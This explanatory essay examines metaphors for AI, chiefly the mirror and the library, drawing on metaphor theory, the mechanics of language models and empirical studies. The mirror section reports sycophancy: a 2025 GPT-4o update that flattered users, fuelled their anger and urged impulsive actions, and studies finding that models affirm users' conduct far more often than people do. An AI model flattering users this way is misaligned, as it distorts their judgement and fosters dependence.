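# Metaphors for AI systems: mirror, library, oracle, weather system, ecosystem and others, and what each reveals and obscures

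## What a metaphor does, and what these metaphors describe

Metaphors for AI describe artificial intelligence systems in terms of something more familiar. Writers have called chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude mirrors, libraries, oracles, parrots and assistants, and have compared AI more broadly to weather and to ecosystems. In a 2023 review of AI metaphors and their importance for policy, Matthijs Maas sorted 55 of them into five groups, according to *Metaphors for AI*, a Making Science Public blog post that surveys the research. Many of the newer metaphors appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they describe large language models, which are programs that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers build chatbots and AI agents from these models.

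A metaphor can be useful without being true, but it creates expectations. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a library will expect it to return what an author wrote, while someone who thinks of it as an assistant will expect it to try to help. Some of these expectations are correct and some are not. Telling which are correct requires an account of how comparisons work and a description of the system plain enough to check the expectations against.

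### Source, target and mapping

Every metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of a familiar thing, the source. A mapping specifies which parts and relations of the source correspond to which in the target.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson studied such mappings in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). One of their best-known examples is ARGUMENT IS WAR. English speakers talk of attacking a position and defending a claim, which Lakoff and Johnson took as evidence that speakers also think of arguing as a kind of fighting. Making Science Public gives a similar example for chatbots, in which anyone who says that Claude came up with a great idea is relying on the mapping CHATBOTS ARE HUMANS. Lakoff and Johnson also held that a metaphor hides some features of its target by highlighting others. The war metaphor draws attention to winning and losing, which hides the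 cooperation between two people who give each other their time in an effort to understand something.

That leaves open which features will carry over. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed a rule. She treated knowledge of a subject as a set of objects with statements about them. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as YELLOW(sun). A relation links two or more, such as REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation links whole statements, as when the sun's attraction CAUSES the planet to revolve. The hearer of an analogy pairs each object b in the source with an object t in the target, and then follows these rules:

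1. Discard the attributes: A(b) does not become A(t).
2. Try to keep the relations: R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
3. Among the relations, prefer those that belong to a connected system, held together by higher-order relations such as cause. Gentner called this preference systematicity.

Her example is the old comparison of the atom to the solar system, in which the sun maps to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. Hearers ignore the sun's yellowness. They also ignore the relation "hotter than" between the sun and the planet, but they carry over the relation "more massive than", because mass belongs to a system with force, distance and motion. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it, whereas a planet hotter than the sun would keep the same orbit.

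Experiments support this account. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults interpreting analogies tend to mention relations and omit attributes. Adults also judge an analogy sounder when its two sides share a connected structure. Gentner conceded that the mapping rules are less regular for metaphors than for scientific analogies. Most metaphors are relational, as when Romeo calls Juliet the sun without meaning that she is yellow or gaseous, but "she's a giraffe" carries over a single attribute, height.

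Many easy criticisms of a metaphor therefore fail because they don't challenge a relation that the comparison depends on. Gentner's example compares a battery to a reservoir, and their different shapes don't weaken the comparison. Likewise, a language model's lack of shelves doesn't refute the library metaphor.

The other consequence is that once hearers have lined up the two sides, they tend to add to the target whatever belongs to the shared system in the source but is missing from the target. Each addition is a candidate inference. This is how an analogy teaches anything new, and also how it misleads. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) stresses that such inferences are not guaranteed. They must be consistent with the mapping and must not contradict what people already know about the target, and if someone has a practical goal, they should be relevant to it.

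### A gas as a box of billiard balls

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of a scientific analogy into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the ways source and target are known to agree, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces these terms to John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

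Hesse's example is a gas pictured as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates her three kinds of analogy with mass, colour and collision cross section (roughly, how large a target each body is for the others). A fuller list, based on what was known around 1860, might be:

| Feature | Billiard balls | Gas molecules | Kind of analogy |
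|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Have it | Have it | Positive |
| Motion and impact | Move, collide, rebound | The same, on the theory | Positive |
| Colour | Coloured | Not coloured | Negative |
| Slowing down | Roll to a stop on the cloth | Keep moving | Negative |
| Cross section in a collision | Fixed by the ball's width | Unknown | Neutral |
| Force at a distance | None, only contact | Unknown | Neutral |

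The neutral rows led to research. In 1860 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *Illustrations of the Dynamical Theory of Gases*, set out to prove the laws of motion for a large number of small, hard, perfectly elastic spheres that act on one another only when they hit. If gases turned out to behave like that, he wrote, "an important physical analogy will be established". If not, the theory would be self-consistent but fail to explain gases. He added that one could replace the spheres with points that repel each other very strongly at a certain small distance and get the same results. The analogy therefore depended on the relations between the particles rather than on their being hard spheres, as Gentner's rules would lead one to expect.

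One example is the viscosity, or internal friction, of a gas. When one layer of gas slides past another, molecules cross the boundary and carry momentum with them. The friction is therefore proportional to N·M·v·l, where N is the number of molecules per unit volume, M is the mass of each, v is their average speed and l is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. Maxwell had also shown that l = 1/(√2·π·s²·N), where s is the distance between the centres of two spheres when they touch. Substituting this for l in the first expression cancels N, so a thin gas should resist motion exactly as much as a dense one.

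This contradicted the evidence of the day, which appeared to show that viscosity rose with density, and Maxwell expected his result to refute the theory. According to the University of Maryland's history of the episode, *New Foundations Laid by Maxwell and Boltzmann*, he tested it himself and found that the viscosity of air stayed constant over a wide range of densities. Earlier researchers had interpreted their pendulum data using the false assumption that viscosity falls smoothly to zero as the gas thins out.

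Other open parts of the comparison turned out to be wrong. If molecules interacted only on contact, as billiard balls do, a gas's viscosity would grow with the square root of its absolute temperature. Maxwell and others measured a steeper rise, with an exponent somewhere between about 0.75 and 1, so molecules must exert forces on each other before they touch. Specific heats were a bigger problem. Theory gives the ratio of a gas's two specific heats as (2 + n)/n, where n is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. For small rigid bodies that can both travel and rotate, n is 6 and the ratio is 4/3, but the measured ratio for hydrogen and oxygen is about 1.4. Physicists did not explain the discrepancy until the twentieth century, when they found that it was a quantum effect, which the billiard-ball model could not have revealed. The size of a molecule was also unknown until 1865,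 when Josef Loschmidt used the same theory to estimate a diameter of about 10⁻⁷ centimetres, some four times too large by modern data.

The billiard-ball analogy was useful because someone derived consequences from it and then checked them. Other analogies have misled researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy describes nineteenth-century physicists who thought the lines in an element's spectrum were like the overtones of a tuning fork, and so looked for harmonic patterns. Quantum mechanics eventually explained the lines in an entirely different way. According to the same entry, it is worse when a misleading analogy becomes entrenched and researchers start to produce data that fit it.

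### Neighbours of metaphor

A metaphor differs from a literal comparison, which carries over both attributes and relations. In Gentner's example, likening another star system to our own suggests that it has a yellow, medium-sized star as well as orbiting planets. She placed analogy and literal similarity on a continuum. A metaphor also differs from a description in general terms, such as "the hydrogen atom is a central force system", which has no details for the hearer to discard. "A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text" is meant as a literal description of this kind, although some writers doubt that any description of these systems is entirely free of metaphor.

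A scientific model may begin as an analogy, but it then has to meet a different standard. The philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, whose distinction the Stanford entry adopts, held that people judge an analogy by how similar the two sides are, and a model by how well it makes sense of the data about the target. Maxwell's spheres met the standard for a model when he calculated a viscosity from them. Most metaphors for AI are far from meeting it. Nobody derives a number from the statement that a chatbot is a mirror, so the statement is hard to refute.

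Some metaphors, such as "neural network", are dead, meaning that people use them without thinking of the original comparison. The phrase compares a web of arithmetic units to nerve cells. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result, somewhat as a neuron responds to the cells connected to it. Engineers now use the term as a plain name and infer nothing from it about blood supply or brain chemistry. But people can start reasoning from a dead metaphor again. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* quotes Michiel Smit's description of an argument in copyright law that if an AI system is a kind of brain, then it learns, and since copyright does not forbid schoolchildren to learn, it should not forbid the training of AI either. Dead metaphors can mislead designers too. Dave Murray-Rust and two colleagues argued in 2022 that everyday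 technical words still bring in unwarranted associations, as when "learning" suggests that a program generalises the way people do, or when "bias" implies that an unbiased model is possible.

### How a language model works

A language model is a long calculation on tokens, which are short strings of characters, either whole words or pieces of them. It takes a sequence of tokens and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

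Training sets those numbers, which start out random. Developers assemble trillions of tokens from web pages, books, program code and other sources, run a stretch of this text through the model, and compare the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. An automatic procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. The parameters come to reflect rules of grammar and facts such as the names of capital cities because these make the next token easier to predict, and developers don't enter them by hand.

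Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and that only three words can follow, to keep the arithmetic short. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Model's probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.962 | 0.594 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.034 | 0.257 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.149 |

If the training text continues with "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.80, about 0.22. If the writer mistakenly put "Sydney", the penalty is −ln 0.15, about 1.90, and the adjustment raises the probability of "Sydney". This training aims to predict the text as people wrote it, including their errors.

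To generate text, a program samples one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the calculation again on the longer sequence. With the first column of figures, about 15 runs in 100 would continue with "Sydney". The same procedure produces both the right city and the wrong one. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before sampling. The program replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Low temperatures favour the most likely token and high ones give the others more of a chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

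At this point the model is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They train it on examples of an assistant answering well. They also have people or other models judge which of two answers is better, then adjust the parameters to make answers like the preferred one more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can instead set tasks and reward any answer that passes an automatic check.

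A base model's probabilities estimate how existing text would continue. After post-training, they also reflect which answers earned high scores, and the result may not read like any existing body of text. The common remark that a chatbot "just predicts the next word" accurately describes how the output appears, one token at a time, but conveys little about what post-training rewarded.

The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user supplies. In ordinary use the model's parameters do not change, so a chatbot can refer back to an earlier remark because the remark is still in the window. When a chatbot appears to remember a conversation from last month, it is usually because other software saved some notes and put them back in the window.

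An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The developer describes the tools and the format for requesting them in the context window. When the model produces a request in that format, an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the window, and the model continues from there. An agent fixing a software bug may repeat this loop hundreds of times as it reads files, changes them and runs tests. Because the program acts on the model's requests, an unlucky sample can delete a file, which is more serious than the wrong sentence it would give the user in a chat.

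### Why these systems attract metaphors

People use metaphors for AI partly because it is new. Making Science Public describes the crystal balls, oracles and wizards of the early chatbot period as attempts to make something strange familiar. By 2025 academic writers had largely switched to less flattering metaphors, such as funhouse mirrors and snake oil.

Another part is that people only partly understand how the systems work. Developers can write down every step of the calculation and print out every parameter, but they generally cannot tell from those numbers why a model gave a particular answer or what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. Researchers have traced some of the internal mechanisms, but they still have to run the system to find out much of its behaviour. In Hesse's terms, the neutral analogy is very large, so any comparison can suggest many possibilities.

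The system also talks, which may matter more than the rest because of how people come to think of comparisons. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino asked people to argue for a course of action by analogy. Each situation shared its underlying structure with a popular film the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. People follow relations when they interpret an analogy, but surface likeness strongly influences which analogy they think of. On the surface, a chatbot offers fluent, polite, first-person conversation, which until recently only people produced. Human comparisons are therefore likely to come first, whether or not the underlying relations support them.

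A metaphor's effect on people's judgement has to be tested by experiment. Its quality can be examined separately, much as Maxwell examined his spheres, by working out what would follow if the comparison held and then looking at the system. For each metaphor, this means identifying what it leads people to expect of the system's behaviour and risks, and checking whether those expectations are met.

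## The mirror: AI as a reflection of people

People who call a chatbot a mirror may mean that it reflects the culture whose writing it learned from, or that it reflects whoever is typing. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the first meaning in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). People who complain that a chatbot agrees with everything they say usually have the second meaning in mind.

The claim that a model reflects the culture and the claim that it reflects the user predict different behaviour. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty each ask the same model whether the penalty should exist. They should get answers drawn from the same distribution if the model reflects the culture, but opposite answers if it reflects the user. Anyone who switches between the two claims can explain almost any answer after the fact, so each claim needs its own test.

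### Vallor's argument

Vallor set out the comparison in an interview with New Humanist (2024). The algorithm corresponds to the surface of the glass, and the training text to the light that falls on it. Training improves how well the surface returns the patterns in that text. From there the argument goes as follows:

1. A model's output shows people patterns from human writing, but only from the writing that developers collected. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, a review of the book, quotes her complaint that the data overrepresent English and young, white, male subjects in the Northern Hemisphere.
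2. All of that writing comes from the past. A program that developers optimise to reproduce its patterns will carry them forward, and a society that plans by such a program will tend to repeat itself. According to *AI & relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post on the book, Vallor follows the researcher Abeba Birhane in calling AI mirrors "profoundly conservative seers".
3. A reflection of a mind is not a mind. In an interview with Nautilus, Vallor points out that there is no second face behind the bathroom mirror, and that the reflection has no warmth or depth. She regards thinking as a kind of experience. Models have no experience, on her view, so they do not think.
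4. People who mistake the reflection for a mind lose something by it. They hand over decisions and get less practice at giving and weighing reasons, which she calls moral de-skilling. They also come to think less of themselves. Whenever she gives a talk on the subject, she told Nautilus, someone tells her afterwards that people are only predictive machines too.

The age of the data isn't enough to establish the second step, since everything a novelist has read also comes from the past. Vallor has to show that a model can only vary the patterns it has seen. Her evidence in New Humanist was a mistake models made on a simplified version of an old puzzle, in which someone must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without letting one eat another. Asked how to get a single goat across in a boat, models proposed a string of pointless crossings. This is good evidence that the models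 of 2024 sometimes matched a familiar pattern instead of answering the question, but weak evidence that models never do anything else, and the novel results that models have since produced count against it. Vallor grants that a model can create new variations, but denies that it can express anything, because it has nothing inside that needs to come out.

That denial rests on the third step, where the mirror illustrates her conclusion without supporting it. People know that nobody is behind a bathroom mirror because they know how glass works. Whether a language model has experiences is part of what Hesse called the neutral analogy, so we can't simply infer that a model has none because a mirror has none. Vallor's conclusion actually depends on her view of thinking and on the physical differences between brains and models. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods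 behind these models, believes that people understand language in much the same way as the models do, and the mirror comparison gives him no reason to change his mind.

Hudson doubts that AI must stay outside the exchange of reasons. He cites ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which gave people a strong sense of being heard, and asks what more anyone could require. This seems too generous to ELIZA, which imitated a therapist largely by turning the user's own statements into questions and could not justify anything. Hudson makes a stronger point when he says that language models can at least offer justifications. Vallor replies, in effect, that a model makes up its explanations afterwards and that they don't hold up under questioning.

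Her worry about de-skilling still applies, because a manager who lets software choose whom to hire loses practice in judging applicants whether or not the software has experiences.

### Does the reflection keep its proportions?

A flat mirror preserves proportions, so the claim that AI mirrors a culture is wrong if a model's answers don't vary in the same proportions as people's. For example, if 60 per cent of people choose answer A to a question and 40 per cent choose B, but a model gives A 95 per cent of the time, the model gives the minority answer only an eighth as often as people do. Checking only the most common answer would miss this difference. Two people picked at random would disagree 48 per cent of the time, while two of the model's answers would differ less than 10 per cent of the time.

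Sampling temperature alone could do this, but it would have to be very low. The odds of A over B have risen from 1.5 to 19, and solving 1.5^(1/T) = 19 gives T ≈ 0.14.

Training on text pushes in the other direction. If the text favours answer A 60 to 40, a model that gives A with probability p receives an average penalty of −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). The penalty is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and it rises to 1.23 at p = 0.95. (The text may split differently from the public, since some people write far more than others.) Post-training can have a different optimum. Suppose raters prefer A six times in ten and the model scores a point whenever it gives the rater's preferred answer. The average score is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which keeps rising until p = 1, so even a bare majority for A makes it best to give A every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from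 its starting point, but it still pushes the model towards the majority answer.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found something close to the invented case. They asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was post-trained on human feedback, typically assigned a single option a probability above 99 per cent, and did so for approval of Joe Biden.

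The models' political lean differed too. Base models came closest to the views of moderate people on lower incomes. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated people on high incomes, who resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. Hardly any of those raters were over 65, and every model matched the views of over-65s poorly. These models are now outdated. Santurkar and colleagues could not see the data behind them, so the link to the raters is only suggestive.

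Newer models show the same narrowing when they give advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. For each dilemma, ten people chose an action, and 25 models each recommended one 20 times. Where people split about evenly, more than 91 per cent of a model's answers, on average, recommended the same action. Switching between products would not help much, because agreement still exceeded 83 per cent when the researchers took one answer from each of ten models.

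The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out hedging, and they do not claim that an adviser should copy the public's divisions, though a mirror should. Even where people largely agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 per cent of cases, which exaggerating the majority view would not produce.

The image of people that a model gives also depends on how it is questioned. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three models on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. It compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the percentages the model wrote when asked to estimate the answers. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.77, where a higher figure means a flatter distribution. The models' answer probabilities were too narrow, with entropies between 0.17 and 0.51, and their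 written percentages were too flat, at between 0.83 and 0.87. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a particular country's people would, the two measures disagreed about the most likely answer on 37 per cent of questions.

Liu and colleagues also found that one model's written percentages fitted Mongolia second best of the 66, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. This match probably means very little, because Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly, as were the model's.

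Post-training cannot explain every distortion. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary statistical models also narrow the range of answers, perhaps because the best way to predict individuals from little information is to guess near the average. In the same paper, removing safety training from two models raised a measure of spread from 0.85 to 0.90 in one and lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 in the other. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models gave too much weight to rare options in a survey of security experts, the opposite of what happens in the invented example.

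### Less human after post-training

Opinion polls are a narrow test of whether a model mirrors people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses records of behaviour in hundreds of psychology experiments, covering 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed a key to indicate whether a string of letters was an English word, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A model that mirrors people should give some probability to that mistake, so the researchers scored each model on the probability it gave to what each participant did, errors included.

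Base models almost always predict people's responses better than their post-trained versions do. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. But it has been growing. In the Qwen family it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Post-trained models were also worse at picking the response people actually gave, so their more predictable output doesn't fully explain the gap. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference.

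The cultural mirror therefore describes a base model better than the assistant that most people use. Further training can make a model resemble people more or less, depending on what the developer rewards. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model whose developers had trained it further on human choices in experiments. On tasks it had not seen, it predicted people better than it had before that training, by 0.28 standard deviations.

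### Reflecting the user

The best-known evidence for the personal claim is a failed update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

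The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update. ChatGPT's users were much the same people before and after the update, but OpenAI's training had unintentionally made the model more sycophantic towards them.

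Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models, including GPT-4o. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or proposed to do 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Reddit's readers had also seen only the writer's account, so one-sided information doesn't explain the difference.

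The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each compared a sycophantic reply with one that was not:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | Up 62% | Down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | Up 43% | Down 21% |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | Up 25% | Down 10% |

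Neither the tone nor the supposed source significantly changed these effects. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to use the model again. The effects were smallest in the live chat, which comes closest to ordinary use. The researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether anyone later apologised.

It is less obvious that any of this counts as reflection. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong, and a model that replies, "You did what's right for you". This reply flatters the user by contradicting them, whereas a mirror would have returned their doubt. Models also don't always give way to users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models were sycophantic in 58.2 per cent of cases but abandoned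 a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more awkward result for the personal claim, that a model reflects its individual user. In the study, 616 people held spoken conversations with a model about the merits of feminism. In two conditions the model argued for opposing positions, and in a third it had no position to defend. Opinions moved in favour of feminism in that third condition as well. A model that only reflected its users should have left their opinions unchanged or pushed each person further in their own direction. Nearly all the conversations contained sycophancy, which affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with changes of opinion.

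This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments on disputes, which asked people to judge their own conduct. Reassurance bears directly on that judgment, but a model can flatter someone without conceding anything about feminism. One trial on one topic can't settle the question, but it does show that a model can please its users and influence their views at the same time.

### What the mirror leaves out

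Vallor is right that these systems depend on what people have written and pass on its prejudices. She also sees some use in this, because AI has made the scale of racism and sexism in the data very hard to deny. The personal version is useful too, because it reminds users that the wording of a question helps shape the answer.

But *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that prejudice in the data does not explain which biases appear in the output, or the biases that seem peculiar to language models. Some of the explanation must lie in how developers build and train the systems, and the mirror metaphor gives the developer no obvious role. Because people don't blame a mirror's maker for what it reflects, the metaphor makes it sound reasonable for a company to say that its product merely reflects society.

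Developers make choices at every stage. Hudson mentions OpenAI's content deals with *Time*, the *Financial Times* and *Le Monde*, through which the company paid for part of what its mirror would show. Post-training alters the style as well as the opinions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base and post-trained models continue the same opening passages, and reports that post-training moved the results away from ordinary human text. One of Vallor's main complaints is that companies control what the mirror takes in and shows, but she has to make that complaint separately because it doesn't follow from the metaphor.

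The comparison also has no place for action. An agent that deletes a file has changed the room, which a mirror never does.

### A curved mirror

Vallor's metaphor is consistent with all these measurements, because mirrors can be curved. MedHum's essay on her book, *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, quotes her warning that mirrors also "magnify, occlude, and distort what is captured in their frame". The evidence about proportions therefore refutes the idea that AI reflects people accurately, as a flat mirror would, but not Vallor's version of the metaphor.

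The idea that AI is a curved mirror can still be tested if the curve is fixed. Such a mirror distorts every face by the same rule, so someone who knows the rule can work back to the original. Something similar works for language models, up to a point. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used real survey answers to correct the opinion distributions that models produced, which usually brought them closer to the public's. For Claude 3.5, the correction raised the match score from 66.2 to 85.2 with one way of questioning the model, but lowered it from 89.3 to 87.7 with another.

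But there seems to be no single curve. Liu and colleagues got two different distortions from each model by asking in two ways. Removing safety training widened one model's answers and narrowed another's. OpenAI changed the curve within days and didn't foresee the result. If the curve can take any shape, and can change with the question and the version, then the "curved mirror" metaphor is compatible with any finding and can't be used to predict one.

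Part of the metaphor still holds. Even a curved mirror cannot show what was never in front of it, so a model should represent a group weakly or inaccurately if that group wrote little of the training text. That prediction can fail, and the Mongolian result shows how carefully one would have to test it. It also applies only to what comes from the training text, since post-training adds other preferences. More exact claims, such as how many people hold a view that a chatbot has given, require measuring the distortion for that model and that way of asking, then measuring it again after the next update.

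## The library: AI as a store of human writing

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued since 2022 that large language models belong with libraries and printing presses rather than with minds. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot a question is consulting what other people have written. The library metaphor concerns where a model's output comes from, whereas the mirror metaphor concerns its resemblance to the people who wrote the training text. If the library metaphor is right, whatever is true, useful or new in an answer came from a human author, and the machine only delivered it.

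### A technology for passing things on

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) sets out this view. A cultural technology, in the paper's sense, changes how people pass on what they know, as writing, print and internet search did. A social technology coordinates large numbers of people by condensing what they know into a manageable form. In a market, for example, a buyer can act on the price of a good without knowing how the seller produced it. Condensing loses information that nobody can recover from the condensed version. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

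A large model, on their account, does both jobs. It condenses a huge body of text and lets people rework it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language, which no library catalogue can do. Someone who has a chatbot write a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot's personality is a storytelling device. People have long passed on information through invented characters such as Anansi and Peter Rabbit, and a child can learn from Peter Rabbit without believing he is real.

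Farrell and colleagues deny that the model is an intelligent agent. People perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals, and without that, libraries and markets would have nothing to transmit. Farrell and colleagues don't think large models do this, or that more data and computing power will change that, though they see no reason in principle why a machine could never do it.

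*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) describes a language model as a probability distribution fitted to a body of text, and a prompt as a condition placed on that distribution. In this view, a model told to be an agent only produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. It has no beliefs or goals and cannot plan, so to Shalizi, worrying that it will become uncontrollable makes as much sense as having nightmares about "card catalogs going feral".

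Like the cultural mirror, the library metaphor fits a base model better than the finished products. Shalizi concedes in a footnote that training on human feedback aims to some extent at a different distribution from the original text's. His reassurance about safety doesn't follow, because when an agent deletes a file, the file is gone, even if the request to delete it was only a sample from a distribution.

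### Words that no author wrote

Models constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before, which looks like a problem for the library view. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked whether the view can account for these sentences. They call the view bibliotechnism, from the Greek for "book" and "skill".

Lederman and Mahowald distinguish two kinds of meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because she is using it to talk about him. They call this basic meaning, and they stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce it. If her page blows into a broken copier and is copied by accident, the word on the photocopy still refers to the poet, because a causal chain connects the copy to what she wrote. This is derivative meaning. If a model is only a kind of library,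 any meaning in its output must be derivative.

That is easy to accept for copied words. To extend it to new sentences, Lederman and Mahowald work up from simple programs:

1. One program copies single words at random from a body of text. Each word keeps its meaning, but the words don't form a meaningful sentence, even if chance produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They are like sand dunes that the wind has blown into the shape of writing.
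2. Another takes a sentence that a person wrote and swaps in a different name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but perfectly meaningful. The program reliably preserves the structure of the original, so the new sentence inherits that structure along with the meanings of the words.
3. A language model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if its developers had trained it on gibberish. Its new sentences can therefore inherit their meaning too.

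The inherited property has to be intelligibility, because a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." The property doesn't have to be truth, so a model's false statements don't count against the account.

After defending the library view, Lederman and Mahowald raise what they call the novel reference problem. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so no causal chain leads back to an author who did. In a harder version, the model names things that did not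 exist until it produced them. It draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and then uses the names to describe the picture.

If the meaning still comes from people, it must come from some other group of them. Lederman and Mahowald consider four:

- **The raters whose feedback shaped the model.** Models without this training also produce meaningful text, and could probably do the naming task.
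- **The developers.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended the numbers as temperatures. But suppose two teams build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
- **The user.** A program that generates random prompts might hit on this one by chance. The answer would seem just as meaningful, although nobody had intended anything by the question.
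- **The reader.** They find this the most promising option, but a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has drawn in sand, and those mean nothing.

The simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On this view, apples have no desires, because gravity predicts an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does. But attributing an intention to the model lets us predict how it will answer further questions about Marion Starlight without following a calculation over billions of parameters.

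How much this example should change someone's mind depends on how confident they are in interpretationism. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks interpretationism has a 30 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, the example raises their probability that models have intentions from 0.4 to 0.6. If it is false, their probability stays the same. Overall, it rises by 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the example is some evidence, and remark that spiders, and possibly even fish, also have beliefs and intentions. Their experimental evidence is thin, since they had one ChatGPT answer for the first task, had not searched the training text for the name, and expected models to pass the picture task but had not shown that they do.

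In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's output means nothing because the model lacks the intentions that give words their meaning. In the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", for example, only the speaker's intention settles whether the bat is an animal or sports equipment. They extend this to all language, because marks on paper could mean anything until a speaker relies on one set of conventions. On their view, readers can still learn from a model's output.

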